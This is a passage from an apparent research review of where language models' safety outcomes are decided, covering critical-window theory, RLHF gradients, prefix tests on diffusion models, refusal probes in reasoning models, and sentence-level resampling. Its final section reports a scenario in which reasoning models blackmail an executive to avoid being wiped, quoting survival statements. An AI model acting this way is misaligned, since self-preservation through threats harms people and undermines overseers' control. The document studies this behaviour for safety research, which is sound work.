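All these experiments concern requests that a model should refuse, but many unsafe responses don't involve a choice between refusing and complying. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together. A good answer and a dangerous one might both begin "These two medicines" and differ only in a dose in the third sentence or in a warning that the dangerous answer leaves out. A wrong dose could be a pivotal token far from the opening, but a missing warning might not correspond to any particular token. Deception is even harder to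 locate, since every sentence in a deceptive answer could be true.

Partial answers are also common. In Larsen's closer look at Llama-3.1-8B, 83.1% of responses to harmful prompts were refusals, 10.9% gave limited information with caveats and 5.9% complied fully. Some of the partial answers may have been as harmless as OpenAI's safe-completions, but a reader couldn't tell which from the first few words.

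Howard and colleagues tested whether sampling makes otherwise harmless answers harmful. They took prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at a temperature of 2. Safety classifiers judged only 0.7% to 1.4% of these harmful. This is reassuring about random sampling, but it is weak evidence about bad advice or deception, because more than half of the prompts were requests that a model ought to answer, and safety classifiers are unlikely to detect errors such as a wrong dose.

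Researchers have also traced refusals to specific components inside some models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that this doesn't mean that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model. Lin and colleagues' findings are consistent with that caution. The words they found alignment had changed include "Remember", which the aligned model often used to introduce a reminder in the last sentence of its answer.

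## Why the decision concentrates in a few places

Whether a response to a harmful request is safe often depends on its first few words, and safety training changes a model's predictions most at those words. Either could be true without the other. A theory of critical windows concerns where in a response the outcome is decided. Two other arguments concern where training has most of its effect. One is based on the mathematics of the training signal, and the other on the tendency of base models to continue whatever they have started.

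### Critical windows

Image generators called diffusion models turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Some features of the picture, such as whether it shows a cat or a dog, emerge within just a few of those steps. Li, Karan and Chen (2025) call these few steps a critical window in *Blink of an eye* and argue that language models have critical windows for the same reason.

Their theory treats a model's output as a mixture of several kinds of response. For safety there are two kinds, and this requires no special assumption, since we can sort any set of responses into safe and harmful. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of a safe ending after the first t tokens:

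V_t/(1 − V_t) = V_0/(1 − V_0) × P(first t tokens | safe)/P(first t tokens | harmful)

A token is pivotal to the extent that it is more common at that point in one kind of response than in the other. In the earlier example of a reply that begins with "I" or "Sure", the word "Sure" opens 1.7% of the safe replies and 82.5% of the harmful ones. The odds of a safe reply start at 8.7 to 1. Writing "Sure" multiplies them by 0.020, which reduces them to 0.18 to 1, or a 0.15 probability of a safe reply. The four synonyms later in the reply are equally common in both kinds, so they do not change the odds.

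Li and colleagues prove a theorem about an experiment on language models. In the experiment, we delete the last n tokens of a response of a certain kind and have the model write a new ending. When n is small, the new response will nearly always be of the same kind, and when n covers the whole response, the result is a fresh sample from the model. The theorem describes what happens for values of n between these extremes.

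It measures how different two distributions are by their total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let A be a group of responses, such as stories about cats, and B a larger group that contains it, such as stories about cats or dogs. Everything else the model might write, such as stories about cars, is the rest. Suppose that after deleting n tokens, two conditions hold:

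TV(what remains of A, what remains of B) ≤ ε

TV(what remains of B, what remains of the rest) ≥ 1 − ε²

If the model now completes the shortened cat stories, the results will look like B as a whole:

TV(completed from A, B) ≤ ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2)

Here W is the probability of the rest divided by the probability of B. The deletion has removed whatever marked the stories as being about cats but kept whatever marked them as being about pets. The critical window is the stretch of tokens over which the model narrows its output from B to A.

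The proof uses the fact that applying the same random procedure to two distributions can't move them further apart. Completing a text is the same procedure whichever group the text came from, so if cat stories and pet stories look alike when shortened, they must also look alike when completed. A completion could fall outside B only if the shortened text might have come from outside B, which the second condition makes unlikely. Earlier theories of critical windows needed strong assumptions about the shape of the data or worked only for one type of diffusion model.

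For safety, Li and colleagues give an example with two modes, harmful and safe, that produce identical text up to some token. The critical window is the next k tokens, over which the modes become nearly disjoint: a harmful response has a probability of at most ε of still matching a possible safe one. For refusals, the window begins at the first word because the example assumes that every safe response opens with a refusal. The same example covers an Anthropic demonstration in which Claude broke off from a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone. In that case, the window falls in the middle, where Claude starts its search.

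This example assumes most of what needs explaining. The theorem places the decision where safe and harmful text become distinguishable, but doesn't explain why this happens within five tokens instead of 200. If every token multiplied the odds of a safe ending by 1.05, going from even odds to 99 to 1 would take 94 tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions need not hold for any n, in which case the theorem does not apply.

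Even where a window exists, it may be wide. Another of their examples models a maths solution as a series of steps up or down. A strong solver steps up with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window ends after about ln(2/ε²)/(2Δ²) steps, which is 495 when Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. It is narrow only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the solution.

Rare harm is another difficulty. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and B is the harmful group, W is 999 and the bound becomes about 707ε, which is informative only if the safe and harmful texts overlap by less than about two parts in a million. The bound may be loose, but rare harm would be a difficulty even with a tighter one. At this rate of harm, an opening 100 times as common in harmful responses as in safe ones still leaves the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of a safe ending. So in a well-aligned model,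 even a very suspicious opening may not decide the outcome by itself.

### Looking for windows in real responses

To check the theory, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B fill in five blanks, each with two options, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They then cut off its responses at various points and sampled new endings. The chance of getting the original answers back jumped exactly where the two options for a blank first differed. The result could hardly have been different, since each choice was a single word.

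Reasoning problems are a more serious test of whether the decision concentrates in a few places. Li and colleagues took three models' answers to 400 questions from each of several benchmarks, cut them at successive fractions of their length, and sampled 100 new endings at each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. On MATH, a minority of each model's solutions had such a window: 42% for Llama-3.1-8B, 30% for Phi-3 and 17% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Each window covers all the text between two cuts, so it may contain many tokens that each contributed a little.

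Solutions with a window were 36 to 46 percentage points less accurate on MATH, and Li and colleagues conclude that windows often coincide with errors in reasoning. But an answer's probability can jump by more than 0.5 only if it started below 0.5, and answers a model would give less than half the time tend to be wrong. Harder questions would produce the same pattern even if nothing went wrong inside the windows. None of these experiments measured the safety of responses.

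### Where the training signal goes

Critical-window theory describes a fixed model. To explain why safety training changes the opening words most, we also need to know how training affects each position. Young (2026) works this out in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people, or a model trained on their judgments, rate highly.

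Young assumes that training minimises

λ × E[Harm] + KL(model‖base model)

where Harm is a score from 0 to 1 for the finished response and λ sets how strongly training penalises harm. The KL term keeps the model close to the base model. Let h_t be the expected harm after t tokens. If the score is simply 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, h_t is 1 − V_t, and its change at each token is the token effect with the sign reversed.

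The gradient, which gives the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters, follows in four steps:

1. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The gradient of expected harm is therefore E[Harm × ∇ln P(response)].
2. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The derivative of each term, ∇ln P(token t | prefix), is called the score function. It averages zero over the tokens the model might write at that position.
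3. Harm equals h_0 plus the sum of its changes at every token.
4. Multiplying these two sums gives a product for every pair of positions. If the change in harm came earlier than the score, it is already fixed, and the score averages zero. If it came later, the change itself averages zero. Only the products at the same position remain.

The result is

∇E[Harm] = Σ E[Cov(h_t, ∇ln P(token t | prefix))]

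where the covariance is taken over the possible tokens at position t. If all of them lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to the gradient.

In the example with "I" and "Sure", suppose training could adjust only the log-odds of "Sure" against "I". When "Sure" has a probability of 0.1, expected harm changes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.83, or about 0.075. At the four synonyms the rate is zero. The signal at the first word also fades as training succeeds, and once the probability of "Sure" has fallen to 0.001, the rate there is only 0.0008.

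Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which nothing the model writes can change the harm score. The gradient is zero beyond this point. Where the outcome is nearly certain, the gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the position's contribution to the variance of harm, so a position with 1% of another's variance can still have a tenth of its gradient. For small λ, Young shows that the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to the position's contribution to the variance. This would account for the high divergence that Qi and colleagues measured over the first few tokens.

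The derivation of the gradient is sound, but it supports less than Young claims. A real model rarely has a sharp harm horizon. Even after "I apologize", the Llama-2 base model in Qi and colleagues' experiments still gave some harmful responses. The horizon also depends on how the judge scores harm. If a judge scores more detailed instructions higher, the later words of a harmful answer also matter. Young notes that a reward model may have its own harm horizon that doesn't match real harm.

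Training on the opening words can still alter a language model's predictions at later positions where the gradient is zero, because the model uses the same parameters at every position. Young shows that such changes have no effect on harm beyond the horizon, which follows from the definition. Young also predicts that they won't help the model recover from a harmful opening, but the proof doesn't establish this because it covers only responses the model writes itself. Training a model to refuse at the first word might also make it more likely to refuse at the fiftieth after someone else has supplied a harmful beginning, but only experiments can show how much.

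### Whether shallow alignment is optimal

Qi and colleagues described shallow alignment as a shortcut that training takes. Young argues that it is instead the optimal solution to the training objective, so better optimisation or more training would not remove it. We can check this, because a standard calculation gives the distribution that minimises the objective:

P(response) ∝ P_base(response) × exp(−λ × Harm)

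If harm is either 0 or 1, the optimal model's odds of a safe ending are e^λ times the base model's from every prefix, including one that already contains the start of a compliant response.

Suppose a base model answers some request harmfully 70% of the time, and the optimal model does so 0.1% of the time. The odds of a safe ending are then about 2,300 times higher. If the base model had a 1% chance of turning back after a harmful opening, multiplying those odds by the same factor raises the chance to 96%. An optimal model would be shallow only if the base model had almost no chance of turning back.

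Yet Zhang and colleagues found that open models rarely refuse once a harmful answer is under way. Either base models almost never switch to a refusal at that point, or training stops far short of the optimum. Young's formula weights every prefix by how often the model writes it, which could explain the second possibility. A model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes harmful openings, so it gets little practice at recovering from them. On this reading, that is the main reason later tokens receive little training.

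The formula also gives only an average. In reinforcement learning, a single reward often applies to the whole response, so each update also changes the probabilities of late tokens, and these changes cancel out only over many responses.

### Continuing what has begun

Developers also train models on example refusals written in advance. This method, supervised fine-tuning, makes every token of the example more likely, whether or not that token affects harm. Young's result therefore doesn't explain why the effects of fine-tuning should be concentrated at the opening.

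Another explanation is autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a response in the way it began. A base model may be unlikely to start a refusal, but once a response begins with "I cannot help with", the model will usually continue refusing. If it already predicts the later words of a training example well, it learns little from them.

As in reinforcement learning, training pushes up a token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. It also pushes down the other tokens' scores, so the total push is between 1 − p and √2 × (1 − p). If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.20 as the first word, the push is at least 0.8. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.99, the push is at most 0.014, more than 50 times smaller.

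The same limit applies to DPO when the preferred text is a refusal and the rejected text is a harmful answer. If the base model confidently predicts the rest of each response once it has begun, the late tokens provide little training signal. A small update barely changes that confidence, so the next update also acts mostly on the opening tokens.

This argument assumes that training changes the model only slightly. Many small updates can eventually change the later predictions. Weak signals can also add up, so 200 late tokens that each pushed by 0.014 in the same direction would together outweigh the first word.

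The argument also requires the base model to be confident of the exact next word, and the evidence that it is confident is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that base models' branching factor tends to fall as a response gets longer, which supports the idea. But in Shen and colleagues' data, safe responses had an average entropy of between 0.48 and 0.91 nats per token. Even the lowest figure is equivalent to a choice between two words with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19. These figures don't refute the argument, because they come from aligned models under attack and an average can include long stretches of near-certainty. Still, when the next word has a probability of 0.5, the push is at least 0.5, which is not negligible compared with the push on the opening word. At such values, we would expect training to favour the opening only mildly.

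A model can be certain that it is refusing but uncertain how to phrase the refusal. Suppose the base model gives each of four synonyms, including "harmful", a probability of 0.25, and the example refusals always use "harmful". Supervised fine-tuning produces a push of 0.87 at this position. Young's formula produces no push there, because the choice of synonym doesn't affect harm. Comparing late positions like this one in models trained by each method would be a good test of both explanations.

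The outcome can change late in a response as well as early. A harmful passage placed well into a refusal can make the rest of the response harmful, because later text tends to stay consistent with it.

### When decisions and training pressure come apart

Training can change a model most at one position and, by doing so, shift the point where its responses are decided to another. If training works by making "I" nearly certain, the first word accounts for very little of the variance in safety, as in the earlier example, and most of the remaining variation must come from later words. The peak in KL divergence at the opening would then show where the base model's responses were decided, and researchers looking for the aligned model's remaining failures would have to examine the later words.

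A decisive token may also receive no training pressure. If a wrong dose appears in the third sentence of a medical answer and the reward model doesn't detect it, Young's formula gives that token a gradient of zero. Training on example refusals wouldn't help either, because they contain no doses. Critical-window theory would still place a decision at that token if we sort the responses by whether they are actually harmful.

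A single response can also have several windows. Li and colleagues describe a tree in which the model first narrows its output to one broad group of responses, then to smaller groups within it. For example, a model might commit early to answering a question about chemicals and settle only later how specific the answer will be, as in a safe-completion.

Critical-window theory describes only the text. The model's internal state may determine the answer before any token reveals it, and *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines a commitment time that can come before the answer is visible.

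### Position or order

In a model that writes from left to right, the first word of a response is also the first one generated, so we can't tell whether it has so much influence because of its position or because the model chose it first. Diffusion language models let us separate these explanations. The ones discussed here start with a response made up entirely of blanks. At each step, the model predicts a word for every blank but fixes only some of those words, and its predictions can use the fixed words on either side.

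Critical-window theory suggests that the order in which a model fills positions should matter. In one example, Li and colleagues consider a model that fills in blanks in random order and can produce only two texts, which differ at d positions. Once it fills one of those positions, the whole text is determined. If d is 100 and ε is 0.1, the window opens when the model has filled 0.1% of the blanks and closes at 4.5%, wherever those words are in the text. They also show that changing the order in which a model fills positions can change the order in which it settles its choices.

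The decision may be sharper in some types of diffusion model than in others. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, compare models that start from blanks with models that start from random words or numerical noise. For one family of distributions, the critical window takes up a fraction of the process of the order of log(d)/d when starting from blanks and √(log(d)/d) when starting from random words or noise, where d is the length of the text. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.7% against 8% for 1,000 tokens. But the texts in this family are random strings of zeros and ones, so the figures may not carry over to language.

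*Beyond Token Positions* tests generation order and token position in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. When the aligned versions refused a harmful request, "sorry" and "can't" typically appeared as the top predictions within the first 8% of steps and the first 8% of positions. Because refusals came early in both order and position, this result doesn't separate the two.

The researchers therefore fixed a phrase in a 128-token response before the first step and varied only its position. They used a refusal for the base models and the beginning of a compliant answer for the aligned models. The table shows the percentage of responses that a classifier labeled unsafe.

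| Model and phrase | No phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86 | 8 | 17 | 35 | 35 | 42 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66 | 11 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 60 |
| LLaDA aligned, compliance | 1 | 94 | 72 | 51 | 38 | 30 |
| Dream aligned, compliance | 2 | 74 | 32 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Every phrase was in place before the model generated anything, but its effect was much larger at the start of the response than near the end. A plausible reason is that, in terms of Bayes' rule, a word like "sorry" is stronger evidence of a refusal at the start. As a first word it almost always introduces a refusal, while three-quarters of the way through it could belong to many kinds of text.

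In LLaDA, even a refusal at token 96 halved the rate of unsafe responses from the base model. In a left-to-right model, a phrase there could not have influenced the 95 tokens before it, but a diffusion model can condition on the phrase when it generates those tokens. The classifier's input also included the refusal, and the classifier may have given it too much weight, which could explain some of the drop. In Dream, the effect at token 96 was small.

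The table doesn't measure the effect of order, because every phrase came first. A second experiment varied the step. If "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction for any blank at the chosen step, the researchers fixed the word in that blank. In the base models, doing this at the earliest steps made responses safer, but doing it after about step 8 had little effect. That suggests order matters too, but other differences between the steps could have contributed. The researchers left a response unchanged if neither word was the top prediction for any blank, so the number of interventions may have varied by step. The available blanks also change as the response fills up. Fixing the same phrase in the same position at different steps would be a better test.

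Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, reach the opposite conclusion about position. They inserted phrases at various points in the aligned LLaDA model's responses to 100 harmful questions and found more harmful answers when the phrase came later. When it came first, the model often began to comply but soon returned to refusing. However, they used general expressions of agreement at the start and phrases that introduce a further step in the middle. The middle phrases imply that instructions have already begun, so the model may have filled in the rest to match. *Beyond Token Positions*, which found that the beginning matters most, is better evidence because it used the same phrase at every position. The two studies also used different judges.

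Another finding by Xie and colleagues limits what we can learn about ordinary generation from diffusion models. They recorded which blanks LLaDA filled at each of 32 steps, and the average position rose almost in a straight line for both harmless and harmful prompts. LLaDA can fill blanks in any order, but it mostly writes from left to right, so a token's position remains closely linked to when it is written unless a researcher intervenes.

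Diffusion models show how long a possible refusal lasts before the model fixes a word, which ordinary generation hides. *Beyond Token Positions* reports that a refusal word was the leading prediction at some early position in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, but the model fixed one in only 4%. The refusal signal lasted an average of 7 steps in unsafe responses and 21 in safe ones. The 98% probably overstates near-refusals, because the method for finding refusal words also picks up common words. Its list for Dream, where the figure was 96%, includes "really" and "information". The difference in duration is more convincing, and suggests that the outcome often remains open for several steps after a refusal first becomes the model's leading prediction.

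## Decisions made before the answer begins

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. If that reasoning already determines whether the model will refuse, the opening words of the answer only reflect the outcome. The prompt might even determine it before the reasoning begins. This possibility is the main challenge to the claim that a few tokens decide whether a response is safe, and Ri and colleagues present the most direct evidence for it.

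### Predicting refusals from the first token of reasoning

Ri and colleagues tested four openly available reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreak attempts, and 2,885 harmless prompts from tests of over-refusal. They chose hard prompts because the safer models refuse nearly everything in the standard tests. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% of the harmful prompts and Qwen3-8B with 86.9%.

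In the main experiment, each model wrote one response to every prompt, including about 3,900 extra harmless ones. As a model processes a token, it computes activations, the internal numbers from which it predicts the next token. Ri and colleagues took the activations at the first token of the reasoning and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them whether the final answer would be a refusal. They then tested the probe on prompts left out of its training.

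The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen refusal as more likely to be a refusal than a randomly chosen compliant response. The AUROC here was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. When the probe labeled each response as a refusal or compliant, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type) was between 76% and 88%.

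For comparison, a second classifier used only the text of the first token. With harmful and harmless prompts combined, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, while the probe's was between 0.90 and 0.97. Ri and colleagues conclude that the signal is in the activations rather than the word.

This comparison rules out very little. For Olmo, the text classifier scored exactly 0.500 with no variation, as we would expect if the model always began with the same word. The activations, however, reflect the whole prompt. A fairer comparison would use a classifier given the prompt's text. If it did as well as the probe, the probe might only be detecting topics and phrasings that tend to lead to refusals. Crude features of a prompt can have some predictive value. Larsen used features such as word length and the number of sensitive terms to predict which prompts would get inconsistent responses, with an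 AUROC of 0.73.

Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt. The probes predicted poorly over most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. Poor early predictions are unsurprising, since the activations at each position can reflect only the text up to that point. The sharp improvement suggests that the model combines information about the request just before it starts to write.

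After the reasoning began, the activations for refusals and compliant responses became harder to tell apart, then separated again at the end. Five other models, including one with 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Activations in the middle of the reasoning also have to represent whatever the model is writing there, so the pattern probably doesn't mean that the models became undecided. It does show that a probe's success at a single token is a poor measure of how settled the outcome is.

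### How early the outcome settles

To measure that more directly, Ri and colleagues sampled eight pieces of reasoning for each prompt and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They sampled eight final answers from each shortened version and calculated

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Already at the 20% mark, the average was below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further as the cut moved later. If every answer had been a coin flip, it would have been 0.875. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning.

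The average is low, but a minority of cases could still be undecided. We would see a value of 0.2 if 23% of the shortened pieces of reasoning led to coin flips and the other 77% were completely settled.

To find out how much the first fifth of the reasoning decides, we also need to use the same measurement at the start of the reasoning as the baseline, rather than a coin flip. If most prompts lead to the same outcome nearly every time, the value was already low before the first word, and nothing special happens in the first fifth.

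The paper also doesn't make clear whether the models resumed their reasoning after the cut or had to answer at once. If they had to answer at once, the experiment shows that a model stopped at that point would answer consistently, but not that further reasoning would have left the answer unchanged.

Another experiment looked at places where the reasoning seems to switch between refusal and compliance. Three leading models labelled each sentence in four responses to each of 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the responses contained at least one switch. Ri and colleagues then sampled 100 final answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it.

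About 74% of the swings came when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the answers sampled before the swing agreed. Between 71% and 92% of swings, depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect. In the conference version of the paper, Ri and colleagues report that swings had little or no influence in at least 85% of responses.

Most of the apparent deliberation therefore changed nothing. But about a quarter of the swings came while the outcome was still open, and between 8% and 29% measurably changed it, nearly always in the direction of the new stance. A search for pivotal tokens would target these cases. The definition of "locked" is also loose for safety purposes. A model that gives dangerous instructions in one response out of 20 counts as locked into refusing, but the tokens that lead to that one response could still be pivotal.

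Finally, Ri and colleagues compared each model's responses with reasoning switched on and off, using 32 samples of each. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the safety defences they tested showed the same trade-off. Still, in the most extreme case reasoning changed the majority outcome for 30% of prompts, which is a lot if reasoning only elaborates on a decision already made.

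### Variation between prompts and within them

These results seem to leave little for individual tokens to decide. Whether they do depends on which kind of variation we want to explain. Let R be the chance that a model refuses, given only the prompt. The variance in whether responses are refusals, over many prompts and many samples, has two parts:

Var(refusal) = Var(R) + E[R(1 − R)]

Some of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between prompts, since a model refuses some requests much more often than others. The rest comes from differences between samples from the same prompt. A probe at the start of the reasoning can detect the differences between prompts, but it can't predict how later random draws will turn out. The token effects within one response add up to the difference between the outcome and R, the expected outcome for that prompt, so they can explain only the variation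 between samples.

An example shows how compatible the two are. Suppose a model always refuses 30 out of 100 prompts and always complies with another 30. For each of the remaining 40, a single token one-tenth of the way through the reasoning determines whether the model refuses or complies, with equal probability.

A perfect probe at the first token would output each prompt's R, which is 1, 0 or 0.5. It would correctly rank a random refusal against a random compliant response unless both came from the 40 undecided prompts. That happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and the ranking is then right only half the time. The probe's AUROC is therefore 0.92, and its balanced accuracy is 80%. Both figures are within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report. Every outcome in the example is settled by the 20% mark, so later swings make no difference.

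The example reproduces all three main findings, even though one token decides the outcome for 40% of the prompts. That token accounts for all of the variance within prompts, which is 0.10 out of a total of 0.25. If we replaced the token with 100 small nudges spread over the first fifth of the reasoning, the findings would be the same, so we can't tell from them whether influence within a prompt is concentrated.

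These findings narrow down where pivotal tokens could be. If outcomes are settled by the 20% mark, few such tokens can lie in the later reasoning or at the start of the answer. In these models, "I cannot" would then rarely be pivotal, even if a researcher can change a response by inserting it.

It is hard to say how much reasoning models' responses vary within prompts, because the probe experiment used one response per prompt. Larsen's data on ordinary responses give a rough idea. At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of harmful prompts got more than one label in five samples, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 7.4% of a prompt's labels differed from the majority label, which with five samples means the variance in refusal within prompts is at most about 0.074. The model refused 79% of the time overall, for a total variance of 0.164, so at most about 45% of the variance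 was within prompts. The same calculation gives at most 21% for Gemma-3-12B and 79% for Qwen3-8B. The true shares are probably lower, because some of the disagreement came from inconsistent judging.

To test the pivotal-token claim directly, researchers could start with prompts that a reasoning model refuses between 20% and 80% of the time. Phi-4's developers used the same range of success rates to choose maths questions. Resampling from every token in the first fifth of the reasoning would then show whether the refusal rate jumps at particular tokens or changes gradually.

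### Whether the early signal is a decision

A probe shows that activations correlate with the outcome, but the model may not use the information the probe detects. To test this, researchers can change the activations and see whether the outcome changes too, a technique called steering. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five small models answering yes-or-no questions. They trained probes to predict the answer from activations just before the reasoning, then used the probes' directions to push the activations toward the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

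In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on models deciding whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

Both results show that the model uses whatever the probes detect. They are weaker evidence that it has decided before it starts to reason, because in both studies the researchers kept changing the activations while the model was writing. Changing them only before the first token would be a better test.

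How early an outcome becomes predictable also varies with the task. Cox and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher on questions about anachronisms and social norms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On general-knowledge questions, a probe could predict the final answer almost from the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy began near chance and rose gradually. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, so in those models backtracking usually accompanied real uncertainty.

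GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested, can also take much longer to settle. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had it move through a simple maze and interrupted its reasoning at many points to see which of four moves it was most likely to make. In the median case, the most likely move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning, and it switched six times on average before that. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Waiting for the last switch is a stricter test than the one Ri and colleagues used, which explains some of the difference. Even so, early settlement seems to depend more on the task than on the model.

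Reasoning can also strongly affect a model's decision whether to act at all. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, asked Qwen3-8B whether an assistant should speak at a given moment in a group conversation. Without reasoning, it chose to speak at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23%, but it also missed many more of the moments when it should have spoken. Using stricter controls, they found that a probe could detect the reasoning model's decision only as the reasoning progressed. In a version trained to answer directly, a probe could already detect the decision at the prompt. They warn that a probe can look better than it is when one outcome is much more common than the other, or when the text reveals the answer.

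One result seems to contradict the idea that refusals are fixed early. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks a probe's refusal score through the reasoning of several models. It reports that in models with poor safety records, the score stayed high for most of the reasoning on harmful prompts, then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the model complied. Safer models showed little or no drop.

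One reading is that these models are on course to refuse until the last moment. Another is that the probe detects whether the model has recognised the request as harmful, and that the model was going to comply anyway. Sampling many endings from just before the probe's score drops would distinguish the two. If nearly all of them complied, the outcome was settled before the drop.

### Sentences that change the answer

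Resampling avoids the question of what a probe detects, but doing it at every token of a long piece of reasoning is expensive. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore measured the influence of whole sentences. For each sentence, their method has four steps:

1. Go back to just before the sentence and sample 100 rollouts. In each one, the model writes a replacement sentence and continues to a final answer.
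2. Keep the original sentence and sample 100 rollouts from just after it.
3. From the first set, discard the rollouts in which the replacement means roughly the same as the original, according to a model that measures how similar two sentences are.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of answers.

They call the result counterfactual importance:

importance(S) = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

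Without step 3, the score would be close to a token effect for a whole sentence, except that KL divergence has no sign and so doesn't show whether the sentence helped. Step 3 makes the score a measure of leverage, which can be high even when the model was almost certain to write something like that sentence. If the model would write a sentence with the same meaning 95 times out of 100, the score depends entirely on the other five rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues note that the score is also unreliable with so few rollouts.

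They applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten competition maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they analysed one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, scored highest for importance. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations scored lower, although calculations were the most common type. A second model gave similar results.

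In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It started towards the wrong answer, 20, and its chance of success fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, it proposed converting the number to decimal first. Its chance of success rose sharply, and it reached the correct answer, 19.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried a quicker method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence. It completely missed the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model had chosen the right approach but hadn't yet done the calculation. This method made calculations appear to be the most important type of sentence. The same error could affect the 20% result for refusals if the models there had to answer as soon as their reasoning was cut off.

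The study is good evidence that some sentences in a solution matter much more than others. Because it reports averages for each type of sentence, it doesn't establish what share of the total influence those sentences have. It also doesn't measure the influence of individual tokens. The sentences averaged 29 tokens, and the effect of a planning sentence could come from one word or from several.

### Reasoning that leads to blackmail

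In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a safety problem in which the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. In the scenario, which comes from earlier work at Anthropic, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair.

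The researchers collected 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model. They sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence of the reasoning, and a judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Counterfactual importance scores were roughly similar for sentences in which the model assessed the situation, noticed the affair, stressed the deadline, made a plan or stated a wish to survive. This could mean that no type of sentence matters more than the others, but it could also be a flaw in the measure. If a sentence is removed and the model makes the same point three sentences later, the removal has little effect even if the point is crucial.

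Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing within one to four attempts. By this measure, planning sentences had the most influence on the outcome, and survival statements had an importance close to zero (0.001 to 0.003 nats). If the chance of blackmail were 50%, that would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points.

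The result for planning sentences follows partly from the method. In a typical planning sentence, the model plans to email the executive and threaten to expose the affair. In most rollouts where nothing similar ever appears, the model does something other than blackmail, so selecting those rollouts is close to selecting the ones without blackmail.

The result for survival statements doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the statements don't drive the decision, but it isn't conclusive. When a yes-or-no outcome is undecided, two sets of 100 rollouts would typically differ by about 0.01 nats through chance alone. Scores well below that may mean the outcome was already nearly settled where these sentences occurred. Macar and colleagues also caution that survival could motivate a model even if the written statements have no effect.

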